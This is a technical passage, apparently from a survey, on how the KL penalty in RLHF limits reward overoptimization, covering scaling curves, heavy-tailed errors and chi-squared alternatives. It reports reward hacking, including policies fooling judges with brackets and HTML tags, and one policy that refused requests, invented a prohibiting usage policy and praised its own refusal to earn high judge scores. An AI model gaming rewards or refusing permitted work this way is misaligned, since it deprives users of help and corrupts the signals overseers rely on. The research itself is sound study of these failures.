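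For image generation, *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the KL coefficient by each image's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty is therefore weak on poor images and strong on those that already score well, and the average coefficient rises as training succeeds. This is meant to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward late in training, when a decaying beta would give it the most freedom. It also sped up training with little loss of image quality.

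### Reference drift

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book on training with automatically checked rewards on one or a few processors, describes what can happen when the KL coefficient is too low. In a failure that Verma calls reference drift, the training reward rises steadily and the run looks like a success. Meanwhile, the divergence from the reference keeps climbing and the score on a separate evaluation falls, typically between steps 100 and 300, because the policy is exploiting the reward function instead of getting better at the task. Such failures qualify the experience with *Olmo 3*, because a reward that no one refits can still be an imperfect proxy.

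Verma's first remedy is a coefficient of at least 0.001. For a related failure, in which the policy produces repetitive nonsense, Verma advises at least 0.005. These are rules of thumb from a catalog of failures, and the theory suggests they restrict the policy only loosely. Any policy that improves on the reference under the penalized objective gains at least beta × K in reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the divergence K can therefore reach 1,000 nats at beta = 0.001 and 200 nats at 0.005. At the lower floor, L can also be as high as 500, so in a refitting loop the guarantee would require kappa below 0.002.

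The second remedy is to replace the reference with the current policy about every 100 steps, but Verma recommends this only for algorithms designed around a moving reference. If the reference is meant to preserve the original model's abilities, replacing it weakens that protection, and the measured divergence falls even though the policy has not moved back toward the original model. In that case Verma prefers to keep the original reference and either raise beta or stop training earlier.

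## Measured curves of true reward against KL

Lowering the KL coefficient raises both proxy reward and sensitivity, but developers want true reward. In most experiments with a gold reward model, true reward rises with KL divergence up to a peak and then falls. Once KL divergence passes the peak, lowering the coefficient further reduces both true reward and stability, so developers face a trade-off between the two only before the peak.

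### The first curves

Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher gold score. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO. Except in a separate test, the PPO runs had no KL penalty, so the KL divergence kept growing during training.

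Write d for the square root of the KL divergence K. Two formulas fit the gain in gold reward over the initial policy:

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

The fitted numbers a and b depend on the method and the proxy. The paper calls them alpha and beta, but its beta is not the KL coefficient. With b = 0, the gain would grow with the square root of the divergence, as does the upper bound derived earlier for proxy reward. A larger b makes the curve turn down at a smaller divergence.

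Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, a − 2 × b × d = 0, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), with a height of a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning the condition is a − b − b × ln d = 0, so the peak is at

d = e^(a/b − 1)

At the peak, a − b × ln d equals b, so the gain is b × d. In an invented example with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 4.5, or a KL of 20 nats, and the gain there is 0.9 standard deviations of the gold score. By 148 nats the gain is back to zero.

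The shape of the curve around the peak doesn't depend on a or b. At c times the peak's divergence, the gain as a share of its maximum is √c × (1 − ½ ln c) for reinforcement learning and 2√c − c for best-of-n:

| Divergence relative to the peak | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| one quarter | 85% | 75% |
| half | 95% | 91% |
| equal | 100% | 100% |
| double | 92% | 83% |
| four times | 61% | 0% |

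Stopping short of the peak loses less true reward than overshooting it by the same factor. For normally distributed proxy rewards, doubling beta cuts the optimal policy's divergence to a quarter and halves the policy sensitivity constant, L. Starting from the peak of the reinforcement learning curve, doubling beta reduces the gain in true reward by 15%, while halving beta reduces it by 39% and doubles L.

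The same curve gives a rough estimate of how much true reward the convergence guarantee sacrifices. In the invented example, suppose the proxy rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The optimal policy reaches 20 nats, where true reward peaks, at beta = 0.16. If the refit sensitivity, kappa, is below 0.32, the guarantee sacrifices no true reward. If kappa is 0.5, beta must stay above 0.25, which keeps the divergence below 8 nats and the gain below 92% of its maximum. If kappa is 1, the limits are 2 nats and 68%. These figures combine a curve for unpenalized training with a formula for the exact optimum, so they only illustrate the size of the loss.

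### What moves the peak

True reward peaked higher with larger proxies. For best-of-n, both a and b changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every proxy, and only b fell as the proxies grew. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, says that with larger proxies, true reward peaks at a higher KL and then falls more gradually.

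Because b appears in an exponent, small changes in it move the peak a lot. In the invented example, lowering b by 10%, from 0.2 to 0.18, moves the peak from 20 nats to 35 and raises its height by 19%. A KL target or coefficient that suits one reward model may therefore be a poor choice for another.

Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the smaller one because it started from a higher gold score. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

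Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support. They picked it from several candidates using all their data, and checked only that a fit to the low-divergence part of each curve extrapolated to the rest. It can't hold near zero divergence, where its slope is infinite.

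Both formulas describe averages over many prompts, and individual prompts can behave differently. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 samples, the proxy picked the right answer, a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, above the sponge's.

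### Why true reward falls

Random errors in the proxy are not enough to explain the decline. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. The true reward then rises by a fixed share of any gain in the proxy:

share = variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, 80% of every proxy gain is a gain in true reward, however far the policy moves. Noise of this kind makes the curve less steep but never makes it fall.

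Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in true reward to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer ones well past the point where length helps. True reward falls once the responses it scores highest are worse than the policy's other responses.

A lower beta magnifies such errors. If the proxy overrates a response by 0.5, the odds of producing it rather than a correctly rated one are 148 times too high at beta = 0.1 and about 22,000 times too high at beta = 0.05. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare the policy optimal for the proxy with the one optimal for the gold reward, and find that the effect of the proxy's errors on true reward grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. If the true reward is bounded, this growth must eventually stop, because the loss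 cannot exceed the reward's range.

### How much divergence the data can support

More comparisons also raised the gold score in the experiments of 2022, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, below which the reward models did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how a and b depend on the amount of data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one for the best gain a policy can achieve. With M comparisons and a divergence of K, it grows roughly as

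√(min(ln M, K))

Extra divergence is therefore useful only up to a limit that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

The rule comes from a simple model. There is a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The policy sees the results of M comparisons, then picks a relevant response. Its average gain over a policy that knows nothing about the rewards is at most

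σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The part with K is the square-root bound. For the other part, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so picking one gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the highest of about 2pM normal draws, and the expected maximum of that many draws is at most σ × √(2 × ln(1 + 2pM)).

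Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy's gain can come within a factor of about √2 of this upper bound when both the data and the allowed divergence are large. They compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals the full ranking of those responses. The policy then chooses the highest-ranked relevant response among as many as its divergence allows. The same result holds for noisy labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, although the policy may need more comparisons.

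Because of the logarithm, extra divergence requires much more data. With p = 0.01, the limit is 7.6 nats for 100,000 comparisons and 9.9 nats for a million. For normally distributed proxy rewards, this tenfold increase in comparisons reduces the lowest useful beta from about 0.26σ to 0.22σ, or by only about an eighth.

Beyond the limit, the bound is flat, but measured curves fall. The proof assumes an ideal proxy that scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons. Optimizing this proxy further never lowers true reward on average, but optimizing a fitted reward model can. The theory therefore indicates where the gains end, but not how far true reward falls afterward.

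To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter chat model and formed 300 pairs per prompt, for up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained a proxy at each of ten dataset sizes, starting at 600 comparisons, and applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192 (a KL of about 8 nats). They recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached.

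For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. For the larger proxies, the line in √(ln M) explained 98.9% and 97.2%. The results barely changed when the researchers replaced best-of-n with an estimate of the optimal KL-penalized policy, made by reweighting the same 8,192 responses. The fits were only slightly worse with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones.

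This is strong evidence that returns to data diminish, but weaker evidence that reward follows √(ln M). A line in ln M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and it fit slightly better than √(ln M) when the labels were noisy. The two functions have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, differing by at most 4% of the total rise when matched at both ends. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(ln M) fit better by a statistically significant margin.

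Every prompt contributed 300 pairs, so the number of prompts grew with the number of comparisons, from 2 to 1,000. The experiment can't separate the value of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. The gold scores were not normally distributed and had a longer tail on the low side for all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined. They leave tests with human labels and with actual policy training to future work.

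The most important assumption for a refitting loop is that the pairs are chosen without any knowledge of the rewards. A developer who refits violates this assumption by collecting comparisons on responses that earlier labels helped to select. The limit for a fixed dataset therefore does not apply to this data, which could support a larger divergence.

### Curves without a reward model

The same hump appears in methods that skip the reward model, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), where beta again controls how far the policy moves from the reference. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They tried seven values of beta and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written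 ones.

Win rates rose with divergence and then fell. At low values of beta, most runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fit the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in K. A quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so these data don't favor either of the two.

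Unlike in the earlier experiments, the size of the policy mattered a lot. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization with IPO. A likely reason is that the policy in these methods is also its own reward model. Larger reward models also delayed the peak in the 2022 experiments.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective, which many policies satisfy equally well. Suppose the data contain one vote for answer A over B and one for B over A, and the reference policy gives the two answers equally often. DPO then requires only that A and B stay equally likely. A policy that splits its probability between them meets this condition, but so does one that nearly always gives a third answer nobody has rated.

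### Whether the penalty changes the curve

Each value of beta has one optimal policy, with one divergence and one true reward, so changing beta can only move a fully optimized policy along a single curve. But real runs fall short of the optimum, so a penalized run might reach a given divergence by a different route and produce better responses than an unpenalized run would at that divergence.

Gao and colleagues tested this with several KL coefficients, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on the divergence. A stronger penalty made the run settle earlier on the same curve, much like stopping an unpenalized run early. At equal divergence, the penalized policies had higher proxy scores, as expected because the penalized optimum has the highest possible proxy reward at its divergence, but their gold scores were not measurably higher. Gao and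 colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

Only the penalty bounds L once training has converged. If the two ways of stopping give the same true reward, the penalty therefore improves stability without lowering true reward.

Lambert instead writes in the textbook that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimization at a given divergence, though training may need more steps to reach that divergence. Newer experiments provide evidence for both views.

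Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from raising the KL weight in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter judge to predict the gold judge's scores without reasoning first, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against the fine-tuned judge with GRPO. They tried KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and the gold judge's scores eventually fell in a similar way at every weight.

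The weights may have been too low. If GRPO's rescaled rewards are normally distributed, the optimal policy is 50 nats from the reference at a weight of 0.1 and 5,000 nats away at 0.01. The judge's scores are capped at 9, so the actual distances were probably smaller, but none of these weights would keep a policy near 10 or 20 nats. Liu and colleagues also plot the scores against training steps instead of divergence, so although their sweep shows that these penalties did not prevent overoptimization, it does not show whether they changed the curve of score against divergence.

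*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares runs by divergence. Across several KL coefficients, gold reward rose consistently only while the policy stayed near the reference, whereas a method that models where the proxy reward is reliable avoided overoptimization at larger distances. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the region within a fixed distance of the reference and the region where the reward model is accurate. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly argues that a policy under a tighter KL limit still maximizes the same flawed reward.

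The clearest results in favor of a penalty are in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which used it as a baseline for another method. The experiments covered general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, with a learned reward model, and grade-school math problems from GSM8K, with either a language model or a fixed rule checking the answers. The figures are win rates against reference responses for AlpacaFarm and accuracies for GSM8K:

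| Task and source of reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| GSM8K, language model judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| GSM8K, language model judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
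| GSM8K, fixed rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| GSM8K, fixed rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

Without a penalty, policies learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and HTML tags. The most extreme result, a fall to 1.9%, is still compatible with the early-stopping view. In the smaller model's run, true accuracy peaked early and then fell, so stopping near the peak would have avoided much of the decline.

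The AlpacaFarm results suggest that the KL penalty does more than end training sooner, because those runs already used early stopping and the penalty still added 4 to 9 percentage points. However, AlpacaFarm searched for the best penalty strength for each model, so the penalized runs had more chances to do well. The table also doesn't compare policies at equal divergence.

The training algorithms differ too. PPO limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version. Gao and colleagues note that this slows the growth of the KL divergence and seems to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, for reasons they don't know. Liu's version of GRPO has a similar limit. The experiments in which a penalty helped used only one update per batch, so such a limit would have had no effect. This may be why the penalty helped, but no one has tested this explanation directly,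 and the experiments also differ in their models, tasks and rewards.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) suggests more generally that a KL penalty helps only if the starting model's mix of accepted responses is better than the one training would otherwise reach. A checker may accept both correct answers and exploits, and the penalty pulls the mix of the two back toward the starting model's. In one experiment, training without a penalty reduced reward hacking. Raising the coefficient to 0.3 removed this benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

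The larger GSM8K model fits this condition. Training against the language model judge without a KL penalty left the model far worse than it started, and adding the penalty helped. Training with the fixed rule nearly doubled its accuracy, and the penalty made almost no difference. Whether a higher beta will reduce true reward therefore depends on how easily the policy can exploit the reward, as well as how far it moves from the reference model.

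### When the gold judge is wrong too

Liu and colleagues found a case in which the gold judge was a poor stand-in for people. They also trained judges to reason before giving a score, partly by having them imitate the gold judge's reasoning. The gold judge's scores kept rising for policies trained against the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

The researchers read 100 outputs from one of these policies and found the same trick throughout them. The policy refused the user's request, invented a usage policy that prohibited it, and added a note praising the refusal. The gold judge still gave high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target this trick. The policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. This put it ahead of Gemini 2.5.

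If the gold curve never turns down, the proxy may be accurate, or it may share the gold model's weaknesses. With reasoning judges that had not imitated the gold judge's reasoning, the gold reward declined as usual. Imitation may have made the proxy's errors more like the gold judge's, so the gold scores no longer revealed them.

Lambert describes a check from Anthropic that doesn't need a gold model. The researchers split preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against one of the models. If the two models' scores for the policy diverge, the policy is exploiting errors specific to the model it was optimized against. But if labelers tend to prefer long answers, both models will learn that preference, and their scores can rise together while the answers get worse.

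## Where nats mismeasure optimization

Plotting true reward against KL divergence uses nats to measure how much a policy has been optimized. This works within one method, but different methods can reach very different rewards at the same number of nats. What the policy writes can also change a lot while the divergence stays small.

### The same nats under different methods

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling. Both the rise in true reward and its later decline happen at larger divergences with reinforcement learning, so they advise against using KL to compare how much different methods optimize.

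Part of the difference between best-of-n and reinforcement learning comes from how they move away from the reference policy. Best-of-n picks from the reference policy's responses. Its divergence grows only with ln n, and no response becomes more than n times as probable as it was under the reference policy. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy that the previous step produced. For small movements, KL divergence is proportional to the square of the distance moved, so doubling the number of steps in one direction quadruples the divergence. Gao and colleagues measured roughly this quadratic growth in runs without a KL penalty.

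Some of the movement has nothing to do with reward. The chain rule for KL divergence splits the total into two parts:

K = divergence between the two policies' distributions of scores + average divergence among responses with equal scores

Only the part of the KL divergence that comes from shifting probability between reward levels can change the average reward. The optimal KL-penalized policy keeps the other part at zero, because it preserves the proportions of equally rewarded responses, but a trained policy may not. Suppose the reference policy has 1,000 equally likely wordings of an answer, all with the same score, and training settles on one of them. This adds ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, without increasing the reward. At the same 6.9 nats, best-of-n could pick the best of about 2,700 responses. Gao and colleagues also point out the opposite case, in which a tiny, well-targeted change adds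 very few nats but alters behavior substantially.

They found the proxy score a better basis for comparison. Plotted against it, the gold scores of reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike, although reinforcement learning at first needs a larger rise in proxy score to match best-of-n and later peaks at a higher gold score.

The win rate on the proxy is another way to measure optimization. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that a best-of-n response outscores a fresh reference response with probability n/(n + 1), whatever the distribution of rewards. Best-of-10 therefore wins 91% of the time at 1.4 nats. In examples computed by Beirami and colleagues, best-of-n came close to the highest win rate possible at its KL divergence. If a trained policy wins 91% of the time at 20 nats, most of its divergence has not improved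 its win rate.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues prove that KL divergence can fail completely as a limit on optimization. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) as t grows. If the error makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed, then for any average proxy reward and any positive divergence, however small, some policy reaches that reward at that divergence.

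The construction is simple. Take the responses that score above a threshold t, which have total probability p under the reference policy, and raise their total probability to q without changing their relative proportions. For small q, the divergence is about

q × ln(q/p)

Each of these responses is worth more than t, so setting q = c/t raises the average reward by roughly c or more. Suppose that p = 1/t³ and q = 10/t:

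| Threshold t | Reference probability p | New probability q | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 1.06 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 0.02 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 15 |

The gain stays at 15 while the divergence approaches zero. If q shrinks slightly more slowly, as 1/t^0.8, the gain grows without limit and the divergence still approaches zero.

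If the true reward has light tails, the square-root bound for sub-Gaussian rewards limits its increase to at most 0.02 standard deviations at a divergence of 0.0003 nats, so nearly all of the 15-unit gain in measured reward is error.

Exponential tails mark the boundary because raising the average reward by c by shifting probability to outcomes with reward above t takes about c × ln(1/p)/t nats, where p is the original probability of those outcomes. With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, at least along some sequence of thresholds, so the required divergence can shrink to zero. With a normal distribution, ln(1/p) grows as t²/2. Raising the average of a standard normal reward by 1 with this method takes 5 nats at t = 10 and 50 nats at t = 100. The optimal policy achieves the same gain with half a nat.

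Raising beta does not solve the problem. With a heavy-tailed reward, the constant Z in the optimal policy is infinite at every beta, so the penalized objective has no maximum. Real models can produce only finitely many responses, which keeps Z finite, but a few extreme scores may still dominate it. Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this can create new errors where the true reward is itself heavy-tailed, as with trading profits, because the agent would ignore very large gains and losses.

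Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as beta approaches zero if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is light-tailed but has no upper limit. Under these conditions, lowering beta would never cause overoptimization. Since gold scores do fall in experiments, they suspect that the errors depend on the true reward.

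One of their examples shows the harm such dependence can do. True reward follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for responses more than one standard deviation from the mean, but has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 for all others. A very high proxy score then almost always comes from a mediocre response with a large error, so the average true reward of the selected responses never exceeds 1, no matter how high a proxy score is required.

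The reward models tested appeared to have light tails. Starling scored ordinary chat outputs, and both Starling and a smaller reward model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens. On the random sequences, the smaller model's scores looked normally distributed, while Starling's were ambiguous. The highest-scoring sequence found by search would also be a poor exploit, because a policy that wrote it 1% of the time would be 13 nats from the reference and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

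The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so heavier tails may exist further out. But the theorem proves only that harmful policies exist, and training might not produce them. In the last row of the table, the reference policy would write an exploit once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

### Small averages and large shifts

A reported KL divergence is an average over prompts and over the responses to each prompt. The convergence guarantee depends on the largest shift that a change in reward can cause, which can't be determined from an average. *TMS* (2026) uses Pinsker's inequality to show that divergence from the original model limits how far the average score on a set of prompts can change. For scores between 0 and 1 and an average divergence of 0.05 nats, the limit is 0.16. But the policy could have reached that same average by moving 5 nats on one prompt in a hundred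 and not at all on the others. A shift of 5 nats is enough to turn an answer that the original model gives 0.7% of the time into the only answer the policy gives.

The same can happen within a single prompt. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand adds only 0.006 nats to the KL divergence. If users send the prompt a million times a day, they will see the response about a thousand times a day instead of once.

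The policy can reverse its answers while its divergence from the reference stays the same. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers, A and B, equally often on 1% of prompts, and refitting the reward model turns a reward lead of 0.1 for A into an equal lead for B. At beta = 0.02, the optimal policy switches from giving A 99.3% of the time to giving B 99.3% of the time. Its divergence from the reference on those prompts is 0.65 nats before and after. To detect the switch, a developer has to compare the new policy with the previous one, prompt by prompt.

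### Per-token figures and sampling error

A response's divergence is the sum of the divergences at its tokens, so the total can be large even when the per-token figure is small. At 0.01 nats per token, a 24-token continuation has a divergence of 0.24 nats and a 2,000-token answer has 20 nats. The total can also rise while the per-token figure falls. If answers grow from 500 to 2,000 tokens and the per-token divergence falls from 0.02 to 0.01 nats, the divergence per response doubles from 10 to 20 nats. The bounds on how far the policy shifts use the per-response figure.

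Averaging over tokens also hides where the changes are. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared a 32-billion-parameter model with two versions of it that had gone through reinforcement learning. On competition math problems, more than 83% of token positions hardly changed in one version and more than 98% in the other. (The team used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that never exceeds 0.69 nats.)

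The team let the original model write solutions but used the trained version's token wherever the two models differed strongly. Changing an average of 38 tokens per response, or about 4%, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the trained version's level. Conversely, putting about 29 of the original model's tokens into each of the trained version's responses erased the gain.

Any KL figure for a language model is also an estimate, because summing over every possible response is infeasible. The simplest method samples responses from the trained policy and averages their log ratios. The estimate is correct on average but noisy, and *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) notes that its variance grows with response length. For normally distributed rewards, the log ratio under the optimal policy has a variance of twice the KL divergence. At 10 nats, the standard deviation is 4.5 nats, so an estimate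 from 100 responses has a standard error of 0.45 nats. The true divergence is never negative, but when it is half a nat, 31% of single-response estimates are below zero.

A popular alternative adds π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 to each log ratio. The extra term averages zero and prevents negative estimates, but it becomes very large when training has made a sampled response rare. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, tested both methods on a small model trained to write positive movie reviews. The model's average divergence was 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, the simple estimate had a standard deviation of 0.16. The alternative averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54, and Amini et al. attribute its bias to numerical instability.

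Their estimator calculates the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary at each token of a sampled response. It is unbiased, never negative, and lowered the standard deviation to 0.11. They also trained 18 models with this estimator and 18 with the simple one, at KL coefficients from 0.01 to 0.1. Of the models with the best combinations of reward and divergence, 76% were trained with the new estimator.

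Even a better estimator cannot detect changes in responses that it never samples. In the last row of the heavy-tail table, one response in 100,000 is an exploit, so a sample of 10,000 responses would contain no exploits about 90% of the time.

### What a small divergence preserves

Staying close to the reference policy preserves its mistakes as well as its strengths. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen examined this with a model of about 100,000 parameters that solves 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepts the correct answer and one wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model was right 44% of the time, and about 13% of its accepted answers were wrong.

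The optimal KL-penalized policy keeps that 13% error rate among accepted answers at every beta, because all accepted answers earn the same reward. Its accuracy therefore could not exceed about 87%, even if every answer passed the check.

Training without a KL penalty worked better than training with one when the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem. All the problems share the network's parameters, so training on the 63 problems where the checker rejected a wrong answer also made that answer less likely on the one problem where it was accepted. Without the penalty, the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell to about 3%, and accuracy was 97.8%. With a KL coefficient of 0.3, that share stayed at its original level, and accuracy was 82.1%.

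The result depends on where the checker makes its mistakes. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, none of them trained the network away from that answer. At one of the higher learning rates, training without a penalty then raised the share of wrong answers by 60 percentage points, which a strong enough penalty would have prevented. The network is tiny and the researchers planted the wrong answers, so the effect sizes may not carry over to language models.

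### Chi-squared and other measures

The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ² = E_π[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − 1

A response that has become 148 times as probable adds a term of 5 to the average that defines KL divergence, but a term of 148 to the average for chi-squared. In the heavy-tail table, chi-squared rises from about 10,000 to 100 million as KL falls from 1.06 to 0.0003 nats.

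Chi-squared also helps bound reward model error. If e is the root-mean-square error over the reference policy's responses, the average error over the trained policy's responses is at most e × √(1 + χ²), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that for every method of choosing responses, there are cases in which it falls short of some policy with that chi-squared by at least a quarter of this bound.

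Two policies with the same KL divergence can therefore be exposed to very different errors. For normally distributed rewards, best-of-1,000 gains almost as much proxy reward as the optimal policy at the same 5.9 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 500, compared with about 136,000 for the optimal policy. With a typical error of 0.1 standard deviations, the bound on the average error is 2.2 standard deviations for best-of-1,000 and 37 for the optimal policy.

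Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use chi-squared to guarantee a minimum gain in true reward. If corr is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and each gain is in standard deviations of its own reward, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − corr²) × χ²)) / corr

With a correlation of 0.9 and a normally distributed proxy, the guarantee ensures some improvement for KL-penalized policies only up to a proxy gain of about 1.65 standard deviations, or 1.4 nats. For policies that are optimal under a chi-squared penalty, it holds up to a gain of about 2.3 standard deviations.

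Their RLHF experiment, which used a larger reward model as the true reward, gives weaker support for switching from a KL penalty to a chi-squared penalty. The median true reward over five runs was 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty, 16.37 before training and 9.16 without a penalty. The gap between the two penalties is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27, but the chi-squared runs varied less. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a chi-squared penalty to direct preference optimization with a one-line change. The amount of data the modified method needs to match a given policy depends on that policy's own chi-squared divergence, rather than the largest among all candidate policies.

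For tasks with many steps, which distributions the penalty compares can matter more than whether it uses KL or chi-squared. In a simulation of insulin dosing, Laidlaw and colleagues found that slightly lower doses at each step could take blood sugar far outside the healthy range. A KL penalty on the dosing choices gave a score of −73,400, no better than the starting policy's −72,600. A KL penalty on how often the policy reached each combination of blood sugar and dose raised the score to −48,900, and using chi-squared instead raised it only slightly further, to −47,600. The two kinds of comparison are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they can differ for agents that take many turns.

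A chi-squared penalty does not improve the tradeoff between proxy reward and stability when rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With a penalty of beta/2 times chi-squared, the optimal policy drops every response whose reward is below a cutoff and weights the others by how far their reward exceeds it. If a share s of the reference policy's responses lies above the cutoff, a small refit that changes rewards by up to delta shifts the policy by at most s × delta/(2 × beta), so the sensitivity is s/(2 × beta). The gain in proxy reward is s × σ²/beta, which is 2 × σ² times the sensitivity, as with a KL penalty. At beta = 0.1 and σ = 1, the gain is 1.8 and the sensitivity is 0.92, compared with 10 and 5 for the KL penalty.

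## Refitting in practice when the penalty is too weak for the guarantee

When beta is below kappa/2, no theorem guarantees that repeated refitting converges. There is also a second threshold, which depends on the current reward model, below which lowering beta further reduces true reward. Experiments with repeated refitting have used coefficients far below kappa/2, and refitting has still often improved the policy. The size of the improvement depended mainly on the choice of data and starting weights in each round.

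### Two critical coefficients

Kappa determines which critical value comes first as beta falls. In the earlier example with normal proxy rewards, true reward peaks at 20 nats, and the two values coincide at kappa = 0.32. With a higher kappa, the guarantee ends before the peak. Between the two values, lowering beta still raises true reward, but refitting may not settle.

With a lower kappa, the peak comes before the guarantee ends. At kappa = 0.2, the guarantee holds until beta falls to 0.1, or 50 nats. Between 20 and 50 nats, refitting converges, but to a policy that has moved too far from the reference. At 50 nats, the reinforcement learning curve has lost 14% of its maximum gain. A developer who lowered beta until the loop became unstable would therefore overshoot the best policy.

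This comparison combines a curve from unpenalized training with a formula for the exact optimum. It also assumes that kappa and the spread of the rewards are the same for every prompt and every round. In practice, refitting should move the peak, because true reward rises further when the reward model is more accurate.

### Extrapolating from one round to several

Gao and colleagues extended their reinforcement learning formula to k rounds, each with a new reward model. They assumed that a and b stay the same in every round, and that d, the square root of the KL divergence, adds up across rounds. Each round then covers a distance of d/k and gains (d/k) × (a − b × ln(d/k)). Over k rounds the total is

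gain = d × (a − b × ln d + b × ln k)

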